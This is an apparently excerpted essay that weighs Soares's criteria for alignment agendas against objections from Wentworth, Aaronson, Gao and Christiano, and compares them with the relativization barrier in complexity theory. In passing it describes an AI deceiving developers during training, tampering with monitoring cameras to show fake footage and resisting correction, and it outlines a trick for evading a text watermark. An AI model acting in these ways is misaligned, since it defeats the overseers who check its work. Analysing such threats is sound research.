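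Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, asked why Wentworth's work passed when one of Drexler's proposals, a restricted language for AI components to share, did not. Soares answered that Drexler hopes people can use narrow AI to end the danger before anyone has to rely on a system that has taken the sharp left turn, while Wentworth hopes to identify the concepts of a system that already has. Soares thinks Wentworth's guess is wrong too, but gives him credit for the attempt.

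Soares also distinguishes between attacking the problem and surviving it when he discusses politics. He says that sufficiently good global coordination would be a way to win, though he doesn't expect it. He thinks an alliance of AI developers would still need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones. Even a complete diplomatic success would fail the aim condition, because nobody would have learned how to direct a highly capable system.

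He is most demanding about interpretability. He thinks it would solve the hard problem only if three things were true:

- The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has taken the sharp left turn.
- The AGI's architecture happens to make it especially easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
- The tools give developers such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

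Soares is sceptical about all three, though he endorses the research and wants people to put more effort into it. The demand about architecture differs from the other two because it depends on what sort of AGI somebody else builds, so interpretability researchers can't meet it by doing better interpretability. Even on the popular agenda he views most favourably, researchers could do everything in their control and still fall short.

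In a footnote tallying his verdicts, Soares counts about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack a piece of the hard problem, plus natural abstractions and perhaps a sufficiently ambitious form of interpretability. He thinks two more, current interpretability and concept extrapolation, might make things slightly safer if other research dealt with the core difficulty. In his view, nine or more assume the problem away or try to avoid it. Roughly four of fifteen therefore pass, and he wrote that he was slightly and pleasantly surprised by how many of the agendas had some bearing on the problem.

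These passes are all under the aim condition, which a researcher can satisfy with a plan. The growth condition applies to results, and none of the approaches has produced a result that anyone knows will hold as a system becomes much more capable. But this only means that the hard problem is unsolved, and Soares would readily agree with that.

### The agendas that pass have little feedback

The objection is stronger given which agendas passed. Soares expected that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, the MIRI-supported work would take a century to yield enough understanding of minds to align them. He believed that hardly anyone was spending much time on natural abstractions, and that nobody was seriously attempting interpretability on the scale he had in mind. Several of the approaches that failed the criteria, such as concept extrapolation, let a researcher run an experiment and learn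 something within weeks. If this pattern isn't an accident, people who follow the criteria will keep choosing work that gives them few signs of whether they are making progress.

Soares also mentions that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, almost every researcher whose novel work he thinks would help with the hard problem if it succeeded. He says this is why it is no coincidence that he feels more positive about their work. There is an innocent explanation, since an organization will naturally fund research it considers important. But largely the same people judge the agendas and fund the ones that pass, and outsiders have few results against which to check their judgement.

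This kind of situation worried Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was spending a year at OpenAI when he gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. He had known about the alignment community since around 2006 and had kept his distance. Even if he agreed that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be as powerless against it as chimpanzees are against us, he still wanted to know what anyone expected him to do about it.

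In his experience, a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. Quantum computing had no large working machines, but its researchers could prove theorems about them. Alignment seemed to him to have neither, so people who had taken a wrong path had no way to find out. He saw a severe risk that the field would treat as important whatever problems its influential leaders named. By 2022 he thought this had changed, because researchers could test safety measures on systems like GPT-3, even though those systems were nowhere near able to destroy the world.

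Aaronson (2023) repeats the argument in *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk, and asks for something outside the researcher that can show when the researcher is wrong. He advises people to start wherever they can make progress, whatever they are worried about. At OpenAI he worked on hiding a statistical signal in GPT's output so that people could later prove where a text came from. He could find weaknesses in it quickly. For example, a student could evade it by asking for an essay on feminism in Shakespeare with the word "pineapple" between every two words, and then deleting the pineapples. This is excellent feedback on a useful tool, but the tool has nothing to do with the hard problem. Aaronson suggests that people might as well pursue such opportunities even if the pessimists are right, and asks what the better agenda would be. Soares would answer that too few people are working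 on it.

Under Aaronson's standard, theoretical work without experiments can still count as science if it produces theorems. One commenter on Soares's post claimed to have done this by designing an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if one of its parameters is high enough, and that still eventually reaches at least human-level intelligence. The design was far too demanding to run, might need an enormously long training period, and relied on the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world. The commenter regarded these as ordinary problems of computer science and was baffled that nobody discussed the result.

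A proof gives limited feedback because it shows only what follows from its assumptions. Theorists of quantum computing can rely on quantum mechanics, which physicists have tested for a century, to connect their theorems to future machines. Alignment theorists have no similarly well-tested theory of minds with which to judge whether their definitions describe the systems people will build. A commenter from outside the field raised this objection to theoretical work on the hard problem in response to *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's streetlight essay. The commenter said such work seemed to lack any reliable sign that it was heading towards something practically useful, rather than producing attractive mathematics that never applies to real systems. The commenter quoted Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning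 unless they keep checking them against reality.

### Where the hard problem and feedback might meet

Tractable work and work that passes can overlap. In a comment on Soares's post, Wentworth said that Soares had misdescribed his research. Wentworth was spending most of his time on how learning systems come to represent abstractions, and he wanted claims he could test on many existing systems, along with theorems extending those claims to new ones. If he can do this, at least one agenda that meets the aim condition has a source of feedback today.

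It is less clear how much researchers could learn from the feedback. A reader of the streetlight essay defended natural abstractions as the best grounded of the theoretical approaches, citing an experiment in which different AI models appeared to represent the world in similar ways even when given unfamiliar data. Someone else replied that the plan could fail even if the mathematical framework was correct. For the plan to work, an advanced AI would have to rely on these shared abstractions so widely that people could find its goal among them and replace it, which the replier thought extremely unlikely. Present models can provide evidence about whether different systems share concepts, but much less about whether people could use those concepts to steer a system smarter than themselves.

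A commenter on Soares's post proposed testing ambitious interpretability without AI, by working out what crows and their relatives are saying to each other. This would show whether anyone can decode thoughts that no human designed, and a failed attempt would put no one in danger.

Another possible meeting point in Aaronson's slides is a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald anyone has seen so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. A learner that settled on grue would make no mistakes until 2030 and then be wrong about every emerald. A goal that matches the intended one throughout training and then departs from it fails in the same way. Aaronson treats the puzzle as a much simpler version of the worry that a system might behave well in training to deceive its developers,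 and says even this version is beyond the learning theory of the 1980s. He suspects the answer involves sparsity, which deep learning encourages through network design and penalties on large parameters.

A proof that certain learners reliably choose green over grue would be legible progress on something close to the hard problem. It wouldn't be a solution, because Soares is concerned with what happens when a system starts gaining abilities in ways its original training didn't control, and the proof would cover only those learners. But a researcher who wanted to satisfy both Soares and Aaronson could reasonably start with such a proof.

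### Wentworth's explanation of why people avoid the hard part

Wentworth accepts that people who work on the hard problem often get no traction. He attributes the field's preference for easier work partly to selection and partly to a habit he calls flinching away. He imagines Carol, a newcomer working on ELK, who notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In extreme cases nobody could then detect a problem, so researchers could no longer rely on finding and fixing faults. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start and goes back to something easier.

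This example is the best reply to the complaint about feedback. In Wentworth's view, Carol first started thinking about the core of the problem just when feedback ran out. If a system may corrupt the evidence about itself, a shortage of feedback is part of what makes it hard to align, and a criterion that rewarded agendas for plentiful feedback would steer people away from that difficulty.

He then lists the reasons Carol might give for turning back. She might say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version would still be useful progress, or that her work only has to help with near-term AI, which could then solve the rest. Most often, in his view, she doesn't think about it. He adds that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalization if argued out of the first.

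But some of the reasons on his list might be good ones. Researchers in every field simplify problems they can't solve, sometimes correctly. The flinching model gives no way to tell whether a researcher turned back out of discomfort or because she had judged the alternatives well. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* complained about this sort of armchair psychology and thought most of the essay came down to a difference in research taste.

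Wentworth denies that the hard problem is beyond everyone's reach. He says that physicists tend to see ways into it as soon as they understand it, and that the work takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He points to people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who seemed to him to be making progress. He would recruit more people like them and keep them mostly separate from the present field, which has drawn heavily on university effective altruism clubs. If he is right, the criteria only look impossible to meet because the wrong people are trying. His evidence is his own impressions, and he doesn't describe any result that the people at ILIAD had obtained. Not all of the essay's reviewers were persuaded. The reviewer who disliked the psychology also said that people at ILIAD were divided about the essay.

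Another objection is that Wentworth claims far too much about which problems researchers should have recognized as hard. In his example of Alice and Bob, Alice is right to give up on ELK, while Bob does easier work on debate between AI systems, which Wentworth thinks achieves nothing important. A commenter replied that people had found theoretical worst-case objections to both ELK and debate, but nobody had proved that either approach was impossible, or that a patchwork of partial methods couldn't work. The commenter suspected that people who declare that trial and error won't work have often just given up at the first difficulty.

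### The nirvana fallacy

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, wrote the most developed reply in the comments. He sympathized with the charge that most alignment work on current systems is streetlighting. But he said Wentworth's conclusion that the whole field had gone astray was a nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting something real because it falls short of an ideal.

Gao compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. For years, some specialists in language and vision insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of their subject. They said the networks learned syntax without meaning, or had no model of the world, so making them larger was no progress towards intelligence. Many people held this view well into the era of GPT models. Gao thinks this view has become hard to defend, and that even the sceptics must now admit neural networks were a large step, whether or not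 something more is needed. He also pointed out that in many fields most work is bad, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the bad work is what spreads and attracts imitators. He also partly agreed that progress on a hard problem needn't look like a direct attack on it. But he thought people can often tell when a piece of work makes neither direct nor indirect progress. His test was to ask whether the work is general enough to remain relevant once the rest of the problem is solved, since solving the rest will probably change several things in ways nobody can yet predict.

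Wentworth's generalizability test is easier to pass than the growth condition, because a team could pass it with one component, while the growth condition applies to a whole solution. Researchers can also partly check generalizability now. If a team's tool for inspecting one type of network is useless on another existing type, the tool has failed. A tool that works on every existing type might still fail on later ones, but the team has at least had a chance to find out that it was wrong.

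Gao replied that research on capabilities had suffered from the same fashions. GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, hardly anyone noticed the paper on how language models improve with size when it appeared, and even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. At the time of GPT-2, it was unclear whether a program that could write a news story about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or an amusement that people would forget. He thought interpretability might be in the same position and could turn out to be either the approach that works or a dead end.

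Wentworth basically agreed about interpretability. He didn't count it as ordinary work on present systems, and although he thought about 90% of it was bad, the pressures on it didn't seem too harmful to him. He would call interpretability plausibly on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it appeared to have. Gao welcomed their agreement that it might be on track but left out the condition about time, which matters a great deal if an approach needs fifty years and has only five.

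The comparison with language models is a good warning against confident claims about the essence of a problem. Experts were sure that they knew what progress on language had to involve, and the approach they dismissed did far better than they expected. But the sceptics eventually had to give ground because researchers could measure whether a larger model predicted text better, and anyone could try the result. Alignment researchers have no measure that both sides accept. The obvious candidate is good behaviour in present systems, but its value as a measure is in dispute, because Soares expects such behaviour to increase and then stop being informative. Gao also chose a case that turned out well. Many approaches that looked like a first step have turned out to be dead ends, and he acknowledges that interpretability might too.

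Other commenters questioned whether researchers need frequent results at all. One observed that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions, and that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first glimpse of an idea to a theory. This commenter thought that in a field without settled methods, researchers most need a willingness to stay confused. Somebody replied that they found this appealing, but that among people aspiring to work this way, only those who were also visibly very clever had so far produced anything that looked on track. Another added that if good work can seem unproductive for years, funders can't easily tell whom to support.

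Einstein's case is also less extreme than it looks, because while working on general relativity he could check his equations against existing, precise measurements of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't explain. A researcher on the hard problem has no such anomaly to check ideas against. The scientists in these examples show that people can go a long time without recognition and still succeed, but they could test their work against known facts in the meantime.

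### Passing by declaring a grander aim

Whether an agenda meets the aim condition depends on what would follow if it succeeded on its own terms, so a researcher might meet it by stating a more ambitious goal. Soares says that if ambitious interpretability researchers set their sights on the sharp left turn, he would count this as a real effort to solve the central problem, even if he had little hope for it. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on the same language model, and one says it wants to understand the model while the other says it wants to learn how to reshape the first AGI before it is too late. Only the second team would meet the condition, even though both would learn exactly the same things over the next year.

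Soares's exchange with Armstrong and Gorman shows that he is aware of the danger. They worry that an AI will learn a simple stand-in for its intended goal. An image classifier might detect treated lung injuries by looking for the drains that doctors insert in the chest, because the drains are easier to spot. When the AI's picture of the world becomes more detailed, the stand-in and the real goal diverge. Armstrong wants the system's goal to update at the same moment, so that an increase in capability immediately improves alignment, or at least changes it.

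This nearly restates the growth condition, and concept extrapolation would have passed easily if declaring an aim were enough. Soares replied that it is easy to say one wants solutions to generalize. The experiments behind the declaration used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matched the word, but in the unlabelled ones it sometimes didn't, as with a smiling face marked "SAD". The algorithm was supposed to notice that the labels might refer to either the expression or the word, and to generate both as candidate goals. Soares asked how research on such classifiers would help with the sharp left turn, and didn't find an answer in their correspondence. Gorman argued for starting there because researchers must scale the alignment problem down to something they can study today, and because some of the methods might carry over, which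 she called a hopeful statement. Armstrong said he had concluded after many years that philosophy and mathematics had stopped producing the key insights, at least for now, and that practical experiments were necessary.

Researchers can't satisfy Soares just by declaring the right aim, because he also judges whether the research would actually lead to it. His judgments on this can seem inconsistent. He marks concept extrapolation down because he can't see how it connects to very capable systems, but he passes natural abstractions even though he rejects the key hypothesis that is supposed to connect it to such systems.

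Treating the two differently can be reasonably defended. Soares can say what would have to be true for natural abstractions to work. Useful concepts would need a common format, fixed largely by the world, that lets people read even an alien mind. He doesn't think this is true in the form the plan requires, but it is a definite claim that people can investigate. He couldn't find a comparable claim in what Armstrong and Gorman told him. That suggests a better version of the aim condition, in which researchers must state a hypothesis that, if true, would connect their present work to the hard problem. They couldn't meet this condition just by rewriting a grant application, and it would give them something to test.

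A sincere aim would also change what the two interpretability teams do next. When someone asked under the July post what ambitious interpretability would involve, Wentworth answered that the tools should keep working when the architecture changes or when a system revises its own concepts while running, and that they should tie structures inside the system to things people can recognize. A team that took this seriously would soon move on from its one language model to very different kinds of network. The aim condition is easy to abuse if judges look at a single experiment rather than at which experiments a team chooses over several years.

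### A fixed picture of the solution

A researcher might also fail the criteria because Soares is wrong about what a solution looks like. One commenter on his post compared his hard problem with the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience. The commenter noted that people who believe in that problem are also quick to say that other researchers aren't addressing it. In both cases it is easy to become attached to a picture of the properties a solution "must" have, and to use that picture to separate the one hard problem from all the others.

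The comparison is only partly fair. Many philosophers who take the problem of consciousness seriously argue that no account of what the brain does, however complete, could solve it. Soares rules out much less, and he names research by other people that he thinks would solve a large part of his problem if it worked. Still, the agendas he favours all try either to identify a concept inside a capable system or to understand minds well enough to aim one. When someone suggested that deferring to human operators might be an easy goal for an AI to acquire, he replied that developers would still need a way to point the system at that goal and make the goal persist. He might not recognize research towards a kind of alignment that involved no separate step of pointing the system at a goal.

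Cotton-Barratt explained that he hadn't worked on the hard part because he couldn't see it clearly, and feared that if he tackled it too early he would produce work that he later judged to have missed the point completely. He compared his indirect approach to that of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who liked to develop general theory around a problem until it could be solved, as a rising sea gradually covers an obstacle. Cotton-Barratt planned to work on various questions related to alignment and return to the central one from time to time, though he admitted that he might never get there. A reviewer who otherwise praised *The Field of AI Alignment* went further. The reviewer thought it somewhat counterproductive to see alignment as a field for solving one given problem, and believed that people with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great work by seeking deep scientific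 understanding.

This defence could excuse almost any research, since anyone can claim that their work adds to the understanding that will eventually solve the hard problem. Wentworth's generalizability test is useful here because researchers only have to explain why their findings would still matter after AI systems had changed a great deal. They don't have to attack the hard problem directly or share Soares's picture of the answer.

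Soares guessed that Ngo was relying on clever ideas that Soares could already see would fail. Ngo answered that he was thinking of ideas nobody had considered yet, and conceded that this made his own position seem unfalsifiable. He thought researchers should do a better job of looking for such ideas, which meant having more people work directly on the possibility that the problem is as hard as Soares believes.

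## The reply that the criteria are necessary conditions and not grades

Both objections treat the criteria as a test that every agenda ought to pass. A defender can reply that Soares was describing what someone must achieve before anyone can safely build very capable AI, not grading his colleagues' work.

Much of Soares's July post supports this reply. He calls a solution to the hard problem necessary but not sufficient, and he endorses work on a variety of other real problems. He also rejects the idea that people who make a poor attempt at the problem, or attempt a different one, deserve more blame than people who never try anything. He considers everyone whose plan he criticizes commendable.

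### A complaint about the whole field

Soares objects to how the field divides its effort. He thinks the large majority of its working hours go to something other than solving the problem he expects to kill everyone. He compares this, a little apologetically, to a field of pandemic preparedness that puts most of its effort into getting people to eat better so that their immune systems will be stronger. The problem there would be that nearly everyone in the field is a nutritionist, and no individual nutritionist would be a failure for not developing vaccines.

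On this view, an agenda that misses the hard problem is acceptable as long as enough others address it. Soares says he doesn't need much hope in any one of those others to be satisfied with how the field spends its resources. He rejects the key hypothesis behind natural abstractions, for example, but he would start to think the odds were favourable if he could say the same about a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas pursued by two hundred people.

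The arithmetic behind this is simple. If n independent agendas each have probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Soares doesn't give a value for p. If it were 1%, four agendas would have about a 4% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred would have about a 63% chance.

The agendas have to be nearly independent for this to work. Suppose all hundred rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true. Each agenda still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only about 10%, because they all fail if the assumption is false.

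One reader asked why it would be hard to find a hundred such agendas, and what $100 billion in salaries and prizes might achieve. Part of the difficulty is probably that researchers who learned about the problem from the same few people are likely to share assumptions about its solution, and hiring more of them would not remove those assumptions. Developers would also have to recognize which of the hundred agendas had worked, which could be hard in an area with so little feedback.

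The portfolio argument also explains why Soares can be pessimistic about nearly every agenda without thinking the problem is hopeless. He calls the problem normally hard and says very little effort is going into it. He worked on it for a few years, failed, and concluded that he wasn't very good at it.

A researcher can accept this complaint about the field and still do other work. Soares had criticized Cotton-Barratt's work on truthful AI, but Cotton-Barratt agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems, though he didn't think everyone should. He would like many researchers to spend a little time trying to understand those problems, even if they then decide they can't make progress and return to their earlier work.

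### What follows from a necessary condition

Soares claims that people can build very capable AI and have it go well only if the hard problem is solved. If he is right, anyone whose agenda would not solve the hard problem is mistaken to say that it is enough to bring about that outcome.

Much less follows about the agenda's value. Two agendas might both miss the hard problem, yet one might prevent a serious accident next year while the other achieves nothing. The condition does not distinguish between them. An agenda that aims at S also isn't necessarily better than one that doesn't, since it might have almost no chance of succeeding.

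A necessary condition can be true even if nobody has met it. A drug that cures an infection has to do more harm to the microbe than to the patient, and this was true before anyone had discovered an antibiotic. The hard-problem criteria could be correct in the same way, but that wouldn't make them useful. A necessary condition helps researchers if it rules out approaches they would otherwise have tried.

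### The relativization barrier

The example concerns the P versus NP question. A polynomial-time machine takes a number of steps that is at most some polynomial in the length of its input, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a machine can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such a machine can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For example, it may be hard to find out whether any route through a hundred cities is shorter than a thousand miles, but it is easy to add up the distances along a proposed route. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

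Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, considered what happens when the machines can consult an oracle. An oracle for a set X of strings is an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a given string belongs to X. Pˣ and NPˣ are the versions of P and NP in which every machine can consult this oracle. A proof relativizes if it remains valid when all the machines in it have the same oracle.

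Many proofs still work when the machines are given an oracle. One standard method is diagonalization, in which a mathematician goes through a list of all the machines of some kind and constructs a problem that each machine gets wrong on at least one input. The lecture notes *Computational Complexity* explain that such proofs typically need only the facts that any machine can be encoded as a string and that one machine can simulate another efficiently. Both facts remain true whatever oracle the machines have.

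Baker and colleagues found an oracle A for which the two classes are equal and an oracle B for which they differ.

The oracle A is one of the hardest problems in polynomial space, or PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time machine can translate any other PSPACE problem into a question about A, so with A as its oracle it can solve everything in PSPACE. Every problem in NPᴬ is also in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory, and work out the oracle's answers itself. A polynomial-time machine with oracle A can therefore solve everything in NPᴬ, so Pᴬ = NPᴬ.

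They built B so that no polynomial-time machine can decide, for every n, whether B contains a string of length n. The problem is in NPᴮ because a machine can check a proposed string with one query to the oracle. Without a proposed string, the machine has 2ⁿ strings to search. If n is 20 and the machine takes at most n³ steps, it can query no more than 8,000 of the 1,048,576 strings.

Baker and colleagues run the machine while B has no strings of that length. If it outputs yes, they leave B unchanged, and the answer is wrong. If it outputs no, they add a string it never queried, and the answer is also wrong. They then repeat the procedure for the next machine, using strings so long that adding them can't change any earlier result. No polynomial-time machine therefore solves the problem, so Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

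A relativizing proof that P and NP are different would also show that Pᴬ and NPᴬ are different, which is false. A relativizing proof that P and NP are equal would also show that Pᴮ and NPᴮ are equal, which is false too. Any proof that settles the question must therefore use at least one step that can fail when the machines have an oracle.

### What the barrier excluded

Mathematicians can apply this necessary condition in advance, by asking whether every step of a proposed proof would survive the addition of an oracle.

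According to Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, essentially all the techniques known in 1975 relativized, so the condition ruled them out. But he also lists important later theorems that relativize, and nobody considers them worse for it, because they answer other questions. A relativizing proof is a failure only if it was meant to settle P versus NP or another question with the same barrier.

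In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues argue that people exaggerated what the barrier excluded. A 1977 theorem established that a machine with a given amount of memory can solve more problems than a machine limited to the same amount of time. The theorem fails for some oracles, although its proof is essentially simulation and diagonalization, the methods people assumed would always relativize. Relativizing proofs certainly couldn't settle P versus NP, but researchers were partly mistaken about which of their methods relativized. Baker and colleagues had been more careful, and said only that ordinary diagonalization seemed unlikely to be enough.

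The best-known way around the barrier involves interactive proofs, in which a polynomial-time checker that can flip coins questions a much more powerful, untrusted prover. A problem belongs to the class IP if the prover can convince the checker when the answer is yes, but has only a small chance of convincing it when the answer is no.

The class co-NP contains the problems for which a machine can easily check a proof that the answer is no. In 1986 Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which some of these problems have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues proved that every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof. Soon afterwards Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a short conversation can verify the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The proofs turn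 logical formulas into polynomials, and Fortnow argues that they avoid the barrier because they use algebraic properties that an arbitrary oracle lacks.

The oracle correctly showed that no relativizing argument could prove that these problems have interactive proofs. Fortnow and Sipser mistakenly took this as a sign that the problems had none. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that the hard problem of alignment can't be solved because all the familiar methods miss it. The barrier also gave researchers reasons to look for new methods. Fortnow says they developed the study of circuits, which model computations as networks of simple logical operations, partly in the hope of finding techniques that don't relativize.

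### Where the comparison fails

Relativization is only an illustration of how a necessary condition can work. Some people in the alignment debate mention P versus NP, but for other purposes. Shimi compared its barriers to the orthogonality thesis. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the question at the far end of a scale of difficulty, and suggests that alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme and might come close to P versus NP.

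The main difference is that the relativization barrier is a theorem and the sharp left turn is a contested forecast. A relativizing proof cannot settle P versus NP, but an alignment method that doesn't satisfy the growth condition may succeed completely if capabilities never generalize in the way Soares expects.

Relativizing proofs also have an exact definition, so two mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof relativizes can go through it line by line. Soares's conditions require more judgement, and he can't point to a definition that would force Armstrong and Gorman to accept his verdict on their agenda.

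The mathematical example therefore supports the logic of the reply by showing that a condition can exclude most of a field's known methods and still be correct and useful. It is not evidence that Soares has found such a condition.

### Christiano's search for failures

In his own research, Christiano applied a filter that is in some ways as demanding as Soares's. ARC says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if its researchers can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down, so they can reject most ideas on paper, without building anything.

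Christiano was trying to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He alternated between inventing a training method and inventing a story about how it fails. The story could be unlikely, but it had to be consistent with everything he knew about the world. He would also reject a method that made AI systems uncompetitive.

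Christiano began with a simple proposal. Developers train an AI to predict what its cameras will record after it takes various actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the AI chooses plans that lead to highly rated videos. In his story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters do. One of its possible plans is to gain influence in ways they can't recognize, and then tamper with the cameras so that they show fake footage. The footage would look better than any real outcome, so the AI would choose that plan. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, but he moved on from the proposal because it was possible.

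Next he considered giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters miss. This fails if the AI's understanding of the world comes from an enormous amount of training that the assistants can't reproduce piece by piece. He then considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand. He imagined an AI that predicts its videos by simulating atoms but has nothing in its model that connects the atoms to the people and objects they make up.

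This last story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano revised it so that the AI caused the same difficulty by reasoning with concepts simpler or stranger than human ones, instead of by simulating atoms. He decided that this version could happen and went back to improving the method. The filter can therefore count against the critic as well as the proposal.

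A reader who was summarizing Christiano's approach for a newsletter worried that it might let one reject any method on the grounds that people can never fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story about how a method fails has to end with something bad happening, and that he keeps adding details, such as what the AI is thinking and why this leads it to kill people, until the story either contradicts itself or convinces him. He admitted that he has to use judgment about when to stop. The reader replied that they still wouldn't know how to apply the approach.

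Christiano thought he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survived every story he could think of, and he accepted that the task might be impossible. Even then, he expected to learn something by identifying simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable. He himself compared this to P versus NP, where researchers who can't answer the question have at least obtained "consolation prizes" about why it is so hard.

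His demanding standard didn't stop ARC from producing research. One of its later results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, over random inputs. The algorithm works from the network's internal parameters and is more efficient than running the network on many inputs and taking the average. ARC hopes that explanations of how networks produce their outputs will eventually let people identify when an unfamiliar input might cause abnormal behaviour. That is relevant to the hard problem, but the algorithm's accuracy is averaged over possible parameter settings, so it can still be inaccurate for a particular network.

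ARC acknowledges that its approach could completely miss methods that work only because real AI systems have a convenient structure. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time. He used the filter to choose his own next step and did not use it to judge researchers who worked differently.

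### When the threat is unlikely

The reply depends on the threat being real. In his comment on Soares's post, Shah left the sharp left turn mostly aside because he was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he expects. He added that his reason was not that everyone would be doomed in that scenario anyway. He cared a lot about finding out how likely it was, and he had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so confident.

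Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still holds a similar view. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He acknowledged some risk that good behaviour won't generalize when AI systems become powerful enough to take over. But he expected people to see problems coming, and thought the larger challenge was getting a company with many competing demands to adopt known safety measures.

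In his June 2022 post, Soares remarked that failing to believe in the hard problem is one sure way to avoid tackling it. This is true, but it gives nobody a reason to believe in the problem, because people who doubt a problem exists will avoid working on it whether or not they are right. If Shah is right about the odds, he is sensible to spend his time elsewhere.

Few people in this debate are certain whether the sharp left turn will happen, so its probability matters. Suppose a researcher can join an agenda with a 1% chance of solving the hard problem, or another that would raise the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point if the turn never happens. If she gives the turn a 20% chance, as Ngo roughly did, the first agenda raises the overall chance of a good outcome by at most 0.2 percentage points and the second by 0.4. If she gives it a 50% chance, the figures are 0.5 and 0.25,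 and she should prefer the first. Even if she accepts that a solution is necessary if the turn comes, she needs to estimate the odds of the turn to choose between the agendas.

Someone with Ngo's estimate might also agree with Soares about the field as a whole. A 20% chance of catastrophe is large, and if hardly anyone is working on it, the first few people to start may each achieve more than they would in a crowded area. People can therefore accept the reply without sharing Soares's confidence, though it is much weaker for those who think catastrophe is unlikely.

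### Surviving without a solution

People might also survive without solving the hard problem, by never relying on a system that poses it. Soares calls this routing around the problem. Drexler's narrow AI services and an international agreement on AI development are both plans of this type. Soares also discusses one called "superbabies", in which more intelligent children would grow up to help with the problem. He says people are welcome to try this, though he doubts there is time.

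Soares doesn't expect any of these plans to work. He thinks Drexler's idea of dividing AI into narrow services faces a dilemma. Either the services leave out what makes intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Even if the services were useful, somebody else might build a general system before the services had made the world safe. One commenter replied that people can build pretty useful AI without getting anywhere near the sharp left turn. Another complained that Soares's circle had repeatedly misrepresented Drexler's ideas, and said this was a likely way for it to have misled the field.

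These arguments are about whether the plans will work. If one of the plans worked, humanity would survive without a solution, so a solution isn't strictly necessary for survival. Soares accepts this in the case of global coordination.

He could still argue that the criteria are necessary over the long term. He points out that building an unaligned AGI costs less each year, so an agreement has to become stricter over time to remain effective. If people will eventually build very capable systems anyway, an agreement only gives them more time to solve the hard problem. But this argument depends on a forecast about politics as well as the one about AI, and some people hope that a prohibition could last.

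Another way to restore it is to change the meaning of "solution". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and says he doesn't care what method people used. If surviving counts as solving the problem, a solution is necessary for survival by definition. But that gives no reason to prefer research on directing a highly capable system over research on anything else that might keep people alive.

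The aim condition is narrower than that, and it can mislead people who treat it as a measure of how much an agenda helps. Research on how countries could verify that others are keeping to an AI treaty would fail it, as would other work on coordination, but this research might be what makes a treaty possible. Soares says the field has contingency plans and no main plan, but which plan should be the main one depends on how likely each is to succeed. Someone who gives a lasting agreement a 10% chance and a technical solution 1% would reasonably see the technical work as the contingency plan.

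### When people use the condition as a grade

Soares may not intend the criteria as grades, but he sometimes writes as though they were. He says that most newcomers end up doing research that seems doomed to him, partly because their stated goals have little to do with the difficult parts. Researchers whose goals do overlap with those parts "get points for taking a swing", even if he expects them to fail, and giving points is close to grading.

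The post was also meant to get more people to attack the hard problem. When the forum LessWrong featured it, the person who announced this wrote that if nobody criticized anyone else's agenda, many researchers could waste a lot of time with nothing prompting them to reconsider. The post's verdicts can influence researchers' choices in this way only if researchers treat them as advice about their own careers.

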